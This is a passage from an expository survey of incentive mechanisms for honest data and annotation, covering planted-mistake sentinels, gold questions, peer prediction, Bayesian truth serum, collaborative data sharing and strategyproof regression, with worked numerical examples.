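This guarantee depends on *q*. If the annotators really caught only 40% of wrong suggestions, the learner would add 100 instead of 200, and more data would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. The learner could estimate *q* from the share of sentinels that annotators correct, if planted mistakes are as hard to spot as real ones. The formula also assumes annotators never replace a correct label with a wrong one.

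With a fixed budget, the learner has to choose which items to send to annotators, how many to turn into sentinels and how large to make the bonus. It is best to sample each item with probability proportional to the square root of the AI's expected squared error on it, so an item with four times the expected squared error should be sent out twice as often.

Using more sentinels increases annotators' effort but yields fewer useful answers, because the learner already knows the answers to sentinels. If ρ is fixed and the learner also pays a flat fee *w* per item, the best bonus is √*w*/ρ, and the learner then spends as much on bonuses, on average, as on flat fees. A fee of 64p and ρ = 0.1 give the £8 bonus in the example. If the bonus is fixed at £8 and sentinels cost nothing to make, the best sentinel rate is about 9%.

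These solutions hold either the sentinel rate or the bonus fixed. If the learner could choose both, then under these formulas it would always do better with rarer sentinels and larger bonuses. A 1% rate with an £80 bonus induces the same effort as a 10% rate with an £8 bonus, and it wastes fewer items. Real annotators might value a small chance of £80 less than a larger chance of £8, which would limit how rare the sentinels could be.

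### How much this saves, and for whom

Yin and colleagues tested the whole design on two datasets. They first estimated approval of Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's post-election messages from a Pew Research Center survey conducted after the 2020 American election. Their method needed about 80% less money than three alternatives to reach the same interval width. They then used a protein dataset and predictions from the AI system AlphaFold to estimate how strongly a chemical modification called phosphorylation is associated with a lack of fixed structure, and the saving was about 70%.

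A program simulated the annotators. It generated their labels from the same model used to set the payments, so they responded to the bonus exactly as the theory predicts. The savings estimate how much the method would save on realistic data if people behaved that way.

In a further test, the intervals were still narrower than those of the alternatives when the simulated annotators put in only 25% to 75% of the effort that the learner expected. A learner could also estimate the effort curve from a pilot study. But the main theory uses the same curve for everyone, although people differ. With the £8 bonus, someone who finds checking twice as tiring would choose an effort of 0.4. In a related model, Vishnoi (2026) shows that arbitrarily small differences in people's ability to verify AI output can lead to sharply different behaviour.

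Money may also matter less than the model assumes. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people reviewed suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions, taken from company reports. They made fewer corrections when correcting took extra work, and a performance bonus had no consistent effect. Attitudes to AI predicted performance best, with sceptics catching more of the errors. The study did not test sentinels, because the bonus did not depend on planted mistakes, but sentinels only work on people who respond to bonuses.

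### When annotators can spot the planted mistakes

An annotator who recognises every sentinel will correct those and accept everything else. Recognising only some of them does less harm. If annotators can rule out enough items to put the chance that an ordinary item is a sentinel at 5% instead of 10%, their effort on it falls from 0.8 to 0.4. In simulations where annotators underestimated this chance by a fifth, the method still did better than the alternatives.

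The safest sentinels are genuine AI mistakes that people corrected in the past, because they look like any other AI mistake. The supply is limited and presumably shrinks as the AI improves. The learner can also alter correct suggestions, which is easier to do in bulk but may leave recognisable traces. The size of the change is also a problem for numerical labels, because a careful annotator may reasonably accept a small error and even a careless one will notice a large one.

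All this assumes the annotator uses only the assistant the learner provides. An annotator who also runs the items through another AI can find where the two disagree, correct those items and collect most of the bonuses without reading carefully. Old mistakes make good sentinels against this only if the other AI still makes them.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, score annotators who may be copying answers from their own AI. The learner has an AI label the questions, then groups the questions by label. Within each group, it scores annotators by how much more often they agree with another annotator on the same question than on two different questions. Someone who copies a similar AI scores close to zero, because the grouping already accounts for most of the information in that AI's answers. People who read the questions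 score higher because their answers share some information that the AI's labels lack.

To test the score, they replaced some real annotators in existing datasets with simulated cheats, including some who copied the older model GPT-4. On comparisons of AI responses, a randomly chosen real annotator outscored a randomly chosen cheat about 85% of the time, against at most 70% for the other methods. The method worked best when the learner used the same AI as the cheats. It cannot reliably catch people who do the work and then blend in the AI's answers. It also needs people to disagree with the AI in consistent ways, so it has little to score if careful people almost always give the AI's answer.

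### Gold questions

An older way to monitor annotators is to mix in *gold questions*, which are items with known answers but no planted mistake. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies a bonus for annotators who pass a test of *n* such questions.

A more precise test lets a careful annotator reduce their effort until they only just pass, which keeps the result uncertain. The variance of the pass-or-fail result therefore shrinks only like 1/√(*n* log *n*) as the number of questions *n* grows, whereas the chance of a wrong verdict would fall exponentially if effort stayed fixed. Since people dislike uncertain pay, the learner's loss from not seeing their effort can shrink just as slowly. At that rate, going from 100 questions to 10,000 divides the loss by about 14.

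A bonus that rises in proportion to the score works better. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the loss then shrinks like 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of checks, and that no other contract has a faster rate. The paper also proposes giving annotators the same comparison twice, because someone who disagrees with an expert about which response is better may just have different taste. This test can miss an annotator who copies an AI, since the copied answers can be perfectly consistent.

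The golden-questions paper recommends gold questions that have near-certain answers and look like the other items. To find them, it uses a reward model, which predicts the response that people will prefer, and picks the comparisons where the model is most confident. In an experiment with 90 people, these questions separated accurate from inaccurate annotators better than obvious attention checks such as "Please select the first option". With annotators who copy an AI, this method is likely to backfire, because if one AI is very confident of an answer, another will probably get it right, and the copier will pass. A sentinel, by contrast, is a gold question that annotators get wrong if they copy the AI.

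### Comparing a stronger and a weaker model

A chatbot sometimes shows its user two responses and asks which is better. The company doesn't pay for these judgments, and it can't check them with gold questions because users write their own prompts. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest generating the two responses with a stronger and a weaker model. Careful users should choose the stronger model's response more often than careless users, who choose at random.

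Let μ be the probability that a fully attentive user prefers the stronger model's response, and η a user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. The user then chooses the stronger model with probability

1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2).

With μ = 0.74, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 74% of the time and a half-attentive one 62%. A user who picks it 31 times out of 50 therefore has an estimated attentiveness of 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.29. The method reduces the noise in these estimates by combining each user's record with the distribution of attentiveness among all users. It alternates repeatedly between estimating each user's attentiveness and estimating that distribution, using expectation-maximisation.

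The choices alone are not enough to separate attentiveness from the gap between the models. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time might be fully attentive with μ = 0.6, or have an attentiveness of 0.2 with μ = 1. Cai and Li therefore assume that μ is known and the same for everyone, and suggest estimating it from a few dozen comparisons that experts have labelled. Their algorithm then converges to the true distribution as the numbers of users and choices grow.

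A simulation had 400 users make 50 comparisons each, using a reward model to generate the attentive users' choices. A language model was then trained on the choices of the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. With μ = 0.74, this filtering raised the trained model's win rate against the untrained version from 60% to 64%. Filtering by true attentiveness raised it to 67%. Filtering had no effect when both responses came from the same model. A very large quality gap between the two responses makes careless users easier to find, but a very weak second response can be a poor training example.

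The method filters data and does not pay for effort, though its estimates of users' attentiveness could be used to award credits or badges. It assumes that users are careless at worst and are not trying to steer the model. It would mistake a careful user who likes the weaker model's style for a careless one, and would probably rate a user who let another AI choose as very attentive.

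## Rewarding honest data when there is no correct answer to check against

Sentinels and gold questions only work if the learner already knows some of the answers. A booking site that asks guests whether they enjoyed a hotel has no correct answers to check theirs against. By Bayesian reasoning, though, a person's own experience should change what they expect others to report. Someone who slept badly should think it more likely that the next guest will sleep badly too. The learner can use this change to reward honesty by comparing each person's answer with other people's. Unlike the leave-one-out payments for numerical estimates, these methods allow for people who choose both what to report and how hard to try.

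### Scoring a forecast

A *scoring rule* pays forecasters according to the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred. It is *proper* if forecasters expect to earn the most by stating what they believe.

The obvious rule, paying forecasters in proportion to the probability they gave to what actually happened, is not proper. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance of rain and the payment is £1 times the stated probability. Saying 70% earns 58p on average, but saying 100% earns 70p. The quadratic rule corrects this by paying twice the probability given to the actual outcome, minus the sum of the squares of all the stated probabilities.

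| Stated chance of rain | Pay if it rains | Pay if it stays dry | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | £0.50 | £0.50 | £0.50 |
| 70% | £0.82 | £0.02 | £0.58 |
| 90% | £0.98 | −£0.62 | £0.50 |
| 100% | £1.00 | −£1.00 | £0.40 |

The logarithmic rule scores a forecast by the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If the forecaster believes the probabilities are *q* but states *r*, misreporting lowers the expected score by the sum of *q* × log(*q*/*r*) over all outcomes. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if *r* equals *q* and positive otherwise. Logarithmic scores are never positive, but the learner can multiply them by any positive number and add a constant without changing which forecast is best.

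### Why paying for agreement fails

Scoring rules need an outcome to compare each report with. When there isn't one, the simplest substitute is another person's answer. In the ESP game of 2004, two strangers saw the same picture and earned points for typing the same word. A player who saw a horse would expect the other to see a horse too, so honesty was a good strategy. *Game-theoretic Mechanisms for Eliciting Accurate Information* (Faltings, 2023) recounts that the game later supplied labelled images for training computer vision systems.

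It is a bad strategy for people with unusual experiences. Take a hotel that is equally likely to be good or poor. Guests like 85% of stays at a good hotel and 45% at a poor one, so before anyone arrives, the chance that a guest will like the stay is 65%. (The probabilities come from Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*.) A guest who dislikes the stay can update in two steps:

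chance that the hotel is good = (0.5 × 0.15) / (0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.55) ≈ 0.21

chance that another guest liked it = 0.21 × 0.85 + 0.79 × 0.45 ≈ 0.54.

For a guest who likes the stay, the same steps give 0.65 and 0.71. The unhappy guest is more pessimistic than before the stay, but still thinks another guest probably liked the hotel. If the site pays £1 for matching that guest's answer, "liked" earns 54p on average and "disliked" earns 46p. Unhappy guests therefore earn more by lying, and the site receives only positive reports.

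### Peer prediction

Miller and colleagues solve this by treating each answer as a forecast of another guest's answer. When a guest reports "disliked", the learner calculates that such a guest should expect the other to report "liked" with a 54% chance and "disliked" with a 46% chance. It then scores this forecast against the other guest's actual report. In the table, the payment is £13 plus £10 times the logarithmic score.

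| Report | Pay if the other guest reports "liked" | Pay if the other guest reports "disliked" | Expected pay for a guest who liked the stay | Expected pay for a guest who disliked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Liked" | £9.60 | £0.57 | £6.99 | £5.40 |
| "Disliked" | £6.76 | £5.33 | £6.35 | £6.09 |

Both kinds of guest now do best by being honest. They don't have to calculate anything themselves, as long as they trust the learner to calculate correctly and expect the other guest to be honest.

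The same payments can reward effort. An honest guest earns £6.68 on average, only 24p more than the £6.44 earned by someone who answers "liked" without paying attention. If a guest would need £1 to make the effort worthwhile, the learner has to multiply the scores by a little over four, which widens the gap between the highest and lowest payments from £9 to more than £37. The learner can lower the constant to keep the average payment down.

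A scoring rule can reward honesty only if what a person observes carries information about the answer used to score their report. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes a failed attempt to elicit honest grades, in which the quantity used for scoring was independent of what the grader had observed, so a grader could do at least as well by always giving the same grade.

The learner also has to know the probabilities, and the guests have to agree on them. Economists call these shared beliefs a *common prior*. According to Faltings, nobody had used the method in practice because of this requirement. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models, allows priors to differ if they are independent draws from one distribution. With enough participants and scorers, honesty is then an approximate equilibrium, where nobody can expect to gain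 more than a small amount ε by lying. The numbers of participants and scorers sufficient for the proof grow slightly faster than 1/ε as ε shrinks.

### Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum of 2004 still assumes a common prior, but the learner doesn't have to know it. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. The answer earns

log(actual share giving this answer / average predicted share),

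where the average is geometric. An answer therefore scores well if it is more common than people predicted, which Prelec calls "surprisingly common".

Suppose the hotel is poor and has many guests, of whom 45% liked it. Guests who liked it predict that 29% of guests disliked it, and guests who disliked it predict 46%. The geometric average of all the guests' predictions is 37%, but the actual share is 55%, so "disliked" scores log(0.55/0.37), or about 0.38. "Liked" is less common than predicted and scores −0.30.

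An unhappy guest can be only 79% sure that the hotel is poor. If the hotel is good, "disliked" scores −0.73 and "liked" scores 0.22. Weighting both cases by their probability, the guest expects to score 0.15 by answering honestly and −0.19 by lying. Honesty has the higher expected score because people who hold an opinion have evidence for it that others lack, so they expect it to be more common than the others predict.

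A second score penalises inaccurate predictions by their Kullback–Leibler divergence from the actual shares. If the two scores have equal weight, they add up to zero across all participants, so the group cannot raise its total score by telling a shared lie.

The proof that the method rewards honesty assumes a very large group. Witkowski and Parkes showed in 2012 that it can reward lying in small groups, and designed a version for yes-or-no questions that works with as few as three people. Both versions require everyone to answer two questions instead of one.

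### When everyone gives the same empty answer

The guests in the peer prediction example could all write "liked" without paying attention to their stay. Each would earn £9.60, compared with £6.68 for honesty, and anyone who switched to "disliked" would earn only £6.76. This is an *uninformative equilibrium*: the learner finds out nothing from the reports, as with the five identical estimates of "20" coats. Faltings cites proofs that every method of paying for agreement on a single question has such equilibria, so the learner can make them unprofitable but cannot eliminate them.

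One approach, the *peer truth serum*, pays more for matches on rare answers. The reward is inversely proportional to how common the answer has been. With past shares of 65% and 35%, a match on "liked" pays £1.54 and a match on "disliked" pays £2.86, so an unhappy guest expects £1.33 from answering honestly and £0.82 from lying. But if the shares are public, everyone can write "disliked" and collect £2.86. A later version keeps the shares private and calculates them from the current answers, so an answer that everybody gives is no longer rare and earns nothing extra.

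When there are many similar questions, the learner can base payments on how often people agree about the same question minus how often they agree about different ones. Dasgupta and Ghosh introduced this subtraction in 2013, and the previous section used it to expose copied AI answers. Honest guests agree about the same hotel 62.5% of the time and about two different hotels 54.5% of the time, so at £1 per match they earn 8p on average. If everyone writes "liked", both figures are 100% and the payment is zero.

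Honesty is also best for each guest if the learner pays for a match with another report on the same hotel and deducts the same amount for a match with a report on a different hotel. An unhappy guest then earns 46p − 35p = 11p on average by answering "disliked" and loses 11p on average by answering "liked".

Many questions have more than two possible answers, and two different answers may both be honest, such as four and five stars for the same hotel. The *correlated agreement* mechanism counts two answers as a match if they occur together more often than by chance. The expected payment for honesty is the sum of the positive differences between the actual and chance frequencies of each pair of answers. Any fixed rule for misreporting replaces some of these differences with smaller or negative ones. Everyone could still earn the same by consistently swapping "liked" and "disliked", but they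 would have to coordinate the swap.

### How many questions people have to share

These payments all measure how much information one person's answers carry about another's. In 2019, Kong and Schoenebeck generalized this to any measure that is zero when the answers are unrelated and never increases when someone distorts their answers. A learner who pays people an unbiased estimate of such a measure gives them no reason to distort their answers.

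Yuqing Kong's *determinant mutual information* does this with a small number of questions. In the hotel example, both guests like the hotel with probability 0.4625, both dislike it with probability 0.1625, and each of the two ways to disagree has probability 0.1875. The determinant of this two-by-two table is

0.4625 × 0.1625 − 0.1875² = 0.04.

A guest who misreports by a fixed rule multiplies the determinant by a number between −1 and 1. Writing "liked" after half of all bad stays halves the determinant, and always writing "liked" makes it zero. The learner pays in proportion to an estimate of the determinant's square, so no such rule can raise a guest's expected pay, whatever rule the other guest follows.

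Two guests who have stayed at the same four hotels provide enough data for this estimate. The learner divides the hotels into two pairs. A pair scores 1 if each guest liked exactly one of its hotels and they liked the same one, −1 if each liked exactly one but they liked different ones, and 0 if either guest liked both or neither. The product of the two scores is, on average, four times the squared determinant.

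That average is only 0.0064 for honest guests. The product is zero about 95% of the time, positive 2.8% of the time and negative 2.1% of the time, so the incentive is real but very noisy. Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, derive the estimate with the lowest possible variance for any fixed number of yes-or-no questions that is four or more. They also prove that no payment of this kind can work with three or fewer shared questions, and that the determinant is the only option with four or five. Other measures become available at six. If the number of questions can vary at random, a different measure needs fewer than three on average.

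The proofs assume that the questions are similar and independent, and that each person follows the same reporting rule throughout. They also assume that people's answers are related only through the true answer. Guests who all copy the hotel's star rating can still collect the payments, like the workers who copied last year's sales figure, because the rating differs from hotel to hotel. Gao and colleagues argued in 2019 that the learner needs some checks against the truth when people can agree on something that takes less effort to observe. Goel and Faltings showed that year that one such check can be enough to make honesty a best choice whatever the others do.

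### When simple agreement is enough

Most of these guarantees concern average pay, but people may also care about risk. In the peer prediction example, a guest who liked the stay and says so has a 29% chance of receiving only 57p. A cautious guest might well lie and write "disliked", which guarantees at least £5.33 but pays 64p less on average.

Zhang, Pennock and Xu (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, require that honest people be at least as likely to earn more than any given amount as they would be using any other strategy. Honesty is then best for anyone who prefers more money to less, however they feel about risk. They find that no existing method achieves this without strong assumptions, and they design one that does for yes-or-no questions.

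For rankings, paying people for agreeing with a peer can reward honesty. In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) pay people according to how many pairs of items they rank in the same order as a peer. If one person ranks three chatbot responses A, B, C and the other ranks them A, C, B, they agree on two pairs out of three. Unhappy hotel guests who were paid for agreement had a reason to lie because they knew in advance that most people like their stay. When nobody has seen two responses before, neither is the favourite, so someone who thinks A is better should expect a peer to think so too.

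The proof assumes that the items are interchangeable beforehand, that people's errors don't depend on which item is which, and that people are more likely to see two items in the right order than in the wrong one. Then an honest ranking gives a person the best distribution of payments if everyone else is honest too. In simulations, and in a test on a dataset of people's sushi preferences, this method's payments tracked the quality of the rankings more closely than the payments from the other methods tested.

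Human feedback for language models may not meet the conditions. If annotators know that most people prefer longer responses, someone who prefers short ones has the same problem as the unhappy guest. Annotators could also coordinate by ranking responses in the order they appear on screen. The guarantee against such coordination assumes that annotators have no shared numbering of the responses, so it would help to shuffle the order for each person.

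### Scoring whole datasets

The same reasoning works when a participant supplies a dataset instead of an answer. The learner trains a Bayesian model on the dataset, uses it to predict data the participant has not seen, and pays the participant the logarithmic score of the prediction.

For example, suppose a hospital supplies the recovery times of four patients. Recovery times have a standard deviation of two days, and the learner has no prior information about the average. It uses the data to predict the average for 16 other patients. With honest data, its prediction has a standard deviation of 1.12 days. If the hospital submits every record three times, the learner treats the data as coming from 12 patients, and the standard deviation falls to 0.76 days. The narrower prediction scores higher if it is nearly right, but it will be badly wrong too often, and the expected score falls by 0.19.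 A rule that paid per record would have tripled the hospital's payment.

Yiling Chen, Yiheng Shen and Shuran Zheng proposed in 2020 to score each dataset by how well it predicts the other participants' data. With two participants, however, each dataset improves the prediction of the other by the same amount, so both earn the same, even if one is a hospital with 1,000 patients and the other a hospital with ten.

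Sim, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning*, combine honesty with a standard of fairness. They define the value of a group's data as

log(probability of the hidden test data given the group's data) − log(probability of the test data without them).

Each participant then receives a *Shapley value*, which is the average amount by which their data raise this value when participants join in a random order. Suppose hospitals A and B have nearly the same data, so each dataset is worth 6 alone and the two together are still worth 6. Hospital C has different data that add 6 whenever it joins. A adds 6 if it joins before B and nothing if it joins after, so it receives 3 on average, as does B. C receives 6.

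Sim and colleagues prove that making pay depend on other people's data gives participants no new reason to lie if the others are honest, everyone agrees on the Bayesian model, and the hidden test data come from that model. The Shapley values add up to the value of all the data together, and honest data maximise this total on average, so no dishonest equilibrium can pay the group more than honesty does. The proof also assumes that nobody can register under several names. It does not cover models trained by minimising a loss, as most neural networks are.

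In the experiments, three participants supplied data for three tasks: a synthetic regression problem, predicting heart disease, and predicting a power plant's output. One participant was either honest or used one of five tricks: withholding half its data, corrupting the outcomes, corrupting the inputs, submitting everything three times, or adding mislabelled synthetic data. Honesty earned the highest average Shapley value in all three tasks. When the researchers added a lot of noise to the test outcomes, some of the tricks earned a higher value than honesty. Poor data make the model less certain, and a less certain model does better on test data that are noisier than it predicts. The experiments tested only a fixed list of tricks, so they don't rule out that another trick could earn more than honesty.

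A limited budget weakens the incentive to be honest. If the learner caps the rewards, manipulated data that reaches the cap earns as much as honest data, as happened with duplicated data in one test. A learner without test data can set aside part of each participant's dataset and use it to score only the others. If it also used that part to score the participant who supplied it, people could make the two parts of their own dataset match.

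It is hard for several organisations to agree on a full Bayesian model. In *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing*, Clinton, Zeng and Chen (2025) instead reward each organisation for submitting data that resembles the others', using a statistical test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. This makes honesty an equilibrium, though in some cases only an approximate one, under weaker assumptions about the data. They tested the method in simulations and on text and images.

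### Paying with better or worse data

Organisations that pool their data often want to use the pooled data, so the learner can reward them with it instead of money. *Mechanism Design for Collaborative Normal Mean Estimation* (Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy, 2023) studies participants who all want to estimate the same average. Each participant's loss is the squared error of its estimate plus the cost of the data it collects.

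Suppose 25 laboratories take measurements with a standard deviation of 10, and each laboratory's loss is its expected squared error plus 0.01 for every measurement it takes. A laboratory working alone would take 100 measurements and have a loss of 2. If all 25 share their data, the best plan is for each to take 20, which reduces each laboratory's loss to 0.4. But a laboratory that takes none and uses the others' 480 has a loss of only 0.21. Kandasamy (2024), in a talk on the work, points out that free-riding roughly halves the free-rider's loss whenever the group is large. In equilibrium, the laboratories take only 100 measurements between them, and their combined loss is 26 instead of 10.

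Requiring 20 measurements from everyone doesn't help, since a laboratory can invent 20 numbers, collect the others' data and ignore its own inventions. The learner therefore makes the quality of what it returns depend on the quality of what it receives. It gives each laboratory 20 of the others' measurements unchanged and adds random noise to the remaining 460. The variance of the noise is

α² × (average of the laboratory's data − average of the 20 unchanged measurements)²,

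where α is about 5.3 in this example. A laboratory that invents its data, or takes too few measurements, will probably be further from the others' average and get noisier data back. The table shows one laboratory's loss when the other 24 follow the plan. Losses are for the worst possible value of the true average, because the laboratories have no prior.

| Measurements taken | Loss with simple sharing | Loss with added noise |
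|---|---|---|
| 0 (invents its data) | 0.21 | 5.00 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 1.02 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| 40 | 0.59 | 0.82 |

Taking 20 measurements and reporting them honestly is now the best choice, and much better than working alone. Two honest averages rarely match exactly, so honest laboratories still receive noisy data, and the combined loss is about 1.8 times the lowest possible. Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy prove that this ratio never exceeds 2.

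The learner also has to anticipate how the laboratories will use the data. They should give less weight to the noisy measurements, and the proof assumes they do this optimally. If the learner set the noise assuming that laboratories take a simple average, a laboratory with a better method could benefit from taking fewer measurements.

The problem is easier when participants have less freedom. If they can withhold data but not invent any, the 20-measurement requirement achieves the lowest possible loss. If they have to use whatever estimate the learner gives them, as when a company installs a model directly on a device, the learner can use noise to bring the loss arbitrarily close to the minimum.

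As with hotel guests, comparing participants with one another can't detect misreporting that they all coordinate. The laboratories could all add 50 to their data and subtract it from their final estimates. None of them would lose anything, but an outsider who used the pooled data would be misled. Comparison also requires other people to submit data. *Incentivizing Truthful Data Contributions in a Marketplace for Mean Estimation* proves that when nobody else in such a market does, a contributor's best response is to collect nothing, since invented data would earn just as much in the worst case.

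Participants may also want to know different things. Huang, Karimireddy and Jordan (2023), in *Evaluating and Incentivizing Diverse Data Contributions in Collaborative Learning*, give the example of national cancer registries that pool data on rare cases, though each registry must put its own population first. In their model, a registry chooses how many cases to collect and from which groups, and it benefits from other registries' data only to the extent that those data improve predictions for its own groups.

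How the registries measure uncertainty determines whether their choices together produce a sensible dataset. Suppose one registry covers four unrelated patient groups and another covers one, with the same cost per case. If each cares only about its worst-estimated group, the first collects half as many cases per group as the second, because it must collect from all four groups to improve its worst estimate. An efficient design would treat all five groups equally, and the registries would do so if both used the *D-criterion*. This is the logarithm of the determinant of the information matrix, a matrix that measures how much information the data provide in each direction. Huang and colleagues show that it is the only commonly used criterion under which self-interested choices support an efficient design.

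Free-riding remains possible, so they also let the learner return a worse model to a registry that contributes too little. In equilibrium every registry contributes enough to receive the full model, so the learner never returns the worse one. This threat works only if registries cannot see intermediate versions of the model during training, because a registry could keep one and use it instead of the worse model.

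## Regression rules under which lying does not pay

A learner can sometimes get honest labels by changing how it fits the model instead of paying for them. This works when participants want the model to predict their own case well. Suppose three people have the labels 0, 0 and 3, and the learner wants one number that fits all three. Least squares, the standard method, minimises the sum of squared errors and so gives the mean, which is 1. The third person wants the number to be 3, and can raise the mean to 3 by reporting a label of 9.

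As with the coat estimates, the learner can prevent this by using the median. The median of these labels is 0 and its squared error is 9, so its approximation ratio is 1.5. The *price of strategyproofness* is the lowest worst-case ratio that any strategyproof rule can achieve. For a single number it is 2, which is the upper limit of the median's ratio. Feldman and Wilf (2011) prove in *Strategyproof Location on a Network and the mini-Sum-of-Squares Objective* that no other deterministic strategyproof rule has a better guarantee.

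The learner could also keep least squares and accept the lies. In *The Effect of Strategic Noise in Linear Regression*, Hossain and Shah (2020) analyze this case when reports must stay within a fixed range. In equilibrium, people whose prediction is too low report the maximum, people whose prediction is too high report the minimum, and everyone else gets exactly the prediction they want. If the range is 0 to 9, the two people at 0 report 0, the third, whose true value is 3, reports 9, and the mean is 3. The squared error is then 18, twice that of the median. With 99 people at 0, one at 3 and a range of 0 to 300, the squared error is 100 times the optimum. Once the model also uses features, the ratio of the equilibrium error to the optimum has no upper limit for a broad set of methods. Hossain and Shah also prove that some strategyproof rule would produce the same model from honest labels,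 so a learner who tolerates the lies never does better than with the best strategyproof rule.

### Why minimising absolute error works

In regression, the learner knows some features of each participant and predicts the label from them. For example, an electricity supplier might forecast each customer's peak demand as a rate times floor area in hundreds of square metres. Ten shops each have an area of 1 and need 2 kilowatts, and a warehouse has an area of 9 and needs 9 kilowatts. The owners want accurate forecasts for their own buildings, because a low forecast leaves them short of power and a high one makes them pay for capacity they don't use. Least squares gives a rate of 1.11, so the forecast is 1.11 kilowatts for each shop and 9.99 for the warehouse. The warehouse's owner can lower the warehouse's forecast to 9 by reporting a need of 7.89 kilowatts.

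Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia (2010), in *Incentive compatible regression learning*, prove that nobody can gain by lying if the learner minimises the sum of absolute errors. (For a single number, this gives the median.) Suppose a shop's true figure is 2, the honest fit forecasts less than 2, and the owner considers reporting 5. Every rate that forecasts 2 or less for the shop then has 3 more absolute error than before, so the fitted rate is still at least as good as the rates close to it. Because the total absolute error is convex (bowl-shaped), the fitted rate is then at least as good as every other rate too, and the exaggeration doesn't change the forecast. If the owner reports less than 2, high forecasts gain error relative to low ones, so the shop's forecast either stays the same or falls further. The same argument in reverse covers forecasts that are too high.

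Under squared error, a label has more influence on the fit the further it is from it, so exaggeration works. Dekel and colleagues show that the same problem affects any convex penalty that eventually exceeds every linear function of the error, unless the model can fit all possible labels exactly.

Minimising absolute error also protects against coalitions. If a group's lies change the model, at least one of the liars gets a worse prediction. This requires a suitable fixed rule for choosing between equally good fits. With the labels 0, 0, 2 and 10, any number from 0 to 2 minimises absolute error. If the learner always takes the midpoint, it predicts 1, and the person with the label 2 can move the prediction to 2 by reporting 4. Always taking the lower of the two middle labels prevents this.

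Chen and colleagues extend the proof to allow the learner to weight some participants' errors more than others' and to add a convex penalty on the coefficients, as long as neither the weights nor the penalty depends on the reported labels.

Another strategyproof rule, the *resistant line*, divides participants into a left and a right group by their feature and fits a line whose median residual (label minus prediction) is zero in each group. Chen and colleagues prove that this rule is group-strategyproof and extend it to several features. In a laboratory study that Huang and colleagues cite, people misreported less under a resistant line than under least squares. Perote and Perote-Peña claimed in 2004 that a broader family of rules was strategyproof, but Chen and colleagues found a counterexample in which someone with a true label of 3 could raise their prediction from 1 to 1.8 by reporting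 1.8.

### Weighting errors by leverage

Minimising absolute error can produce a much larger squared error than least squares does. In the electricity example it gives a rate of 2, which fits the ten shops perfectly but forecasts 18 kilowatts for the warehouse. The squared error is 81, about nine times that of least squares. Chen and colleagues proved that the ratio between the two squared errors is at most *n*, the number of participants, and that no strategyproof rule can guarantee a ratio below 2 in general. For a model with 10 coefficients and 10,000 participants, these results left the best ratio a strategyproof rule can guarantee somewhere between 2 and 10,000.

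In September 2026 Huang and colleagues showed that it is 11. In general it is *d* + 1, where *d* is the number of coefficients, including any intercept. Their rule still minimises absolute error, but it gives each participant a weight based on their *leverage*, which is how much their own least-squares prediction moves when their label rises by one unit. Leverage depends only on the features, lies between 0 and 1, and adds up to *d* across all participants.

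With one coefficient and no intercept, a participant's leverage is their squared feature divided by the sum of all squared features. The warehouse has a leverage of 81/91, or 0.89, and each shop has 1/91, or 0.011. The warehouse's owner could therefore correct the least-squares forecast by misreporting by 1.11 kilowatts, while a shop owner would have to claim 83 kilowatts to get a forecast of 2.

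The learner chooses the coefficients that minimise

*W* = sum over participants of √leverage × |reported label − prediction|.

The weights are 0.94 for the warehouse and 0.10 for each shop, so the learner now fits the warehouse exactly.

| Method | Rate | Forecast for each shop | Forecast for the warehouse | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1.11 | 1.11 | 9.99 | 8.9 |
| Absolute error | 2 | 2 | 18 | 81 |
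| Leverage-weighted absolute error | 1 | 1 | 9 | 10 |

Since the weights don't depend on the reports, the theorem of Chen and colleagues applies and the rule is group-strategyproof.

### Why the ratio is at most *d* + 1

The proof is short. Think of the *n* labels as the coordinates of one point in *n*-dimensional space. The predictions that the model can make form a flat *d*-dimensional surface in that space, and least squares picks the point on the surface that is closest to the labels. Call its squared error OPT. By Pythagoras' theorem, any other fit has

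squared error = OPT + *D*²,

where *D* is the distance between its predictions and the least-squares predictions.

The next step is to show that *D* is no larger than *W*. If the labels equaled the new rule's predictions, least squares would reproduce them exactly. The labels can then be changed back to their real values one at a time. Changing one label by one unit moves the whole set of least-squares predictions by a distance of √leverage, so changing it by the participant's residual moves them by √leverage × |residual|. These distances add up to *W*, so the overall distance between the first and last predictions, *D*, cannot be more than *W*.

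The new rule minimises *W*, so its *W* is no larger than that of the least-squares fit. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the *W* of the least-squares fit is at most

√(sum of leverages) × √OPT = √(*d* × OPT).

So *D*² is at most *d* × OPT, and the squared error is at most (*d* + 1) × OPT. In the electricity example, *D* and *W* are both 1.05, the least-squares fit has a *W* of 1.87, and the final bound is 2.98. With equal weights, the same argument would have *n* in place of the sum of leverages, which is why the older guarantee depends on the number of participants.

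Huang and colleagues proposed the weights. OpenAI's ChatGPT derived the *d* + 1 guarantee and extended it to models whose coefficients must satisfy convex constraints, such as being positive.

### Why no strategyproof rule does better

The worst case has *d* + 1 participants whose features force their predictions to add up to zero. If their labels add up to *t*, their residuals also add up to *t* under every model. Least squares divides *t* equally among the participants, so its total squared error is *t*²/(*d* + 1).

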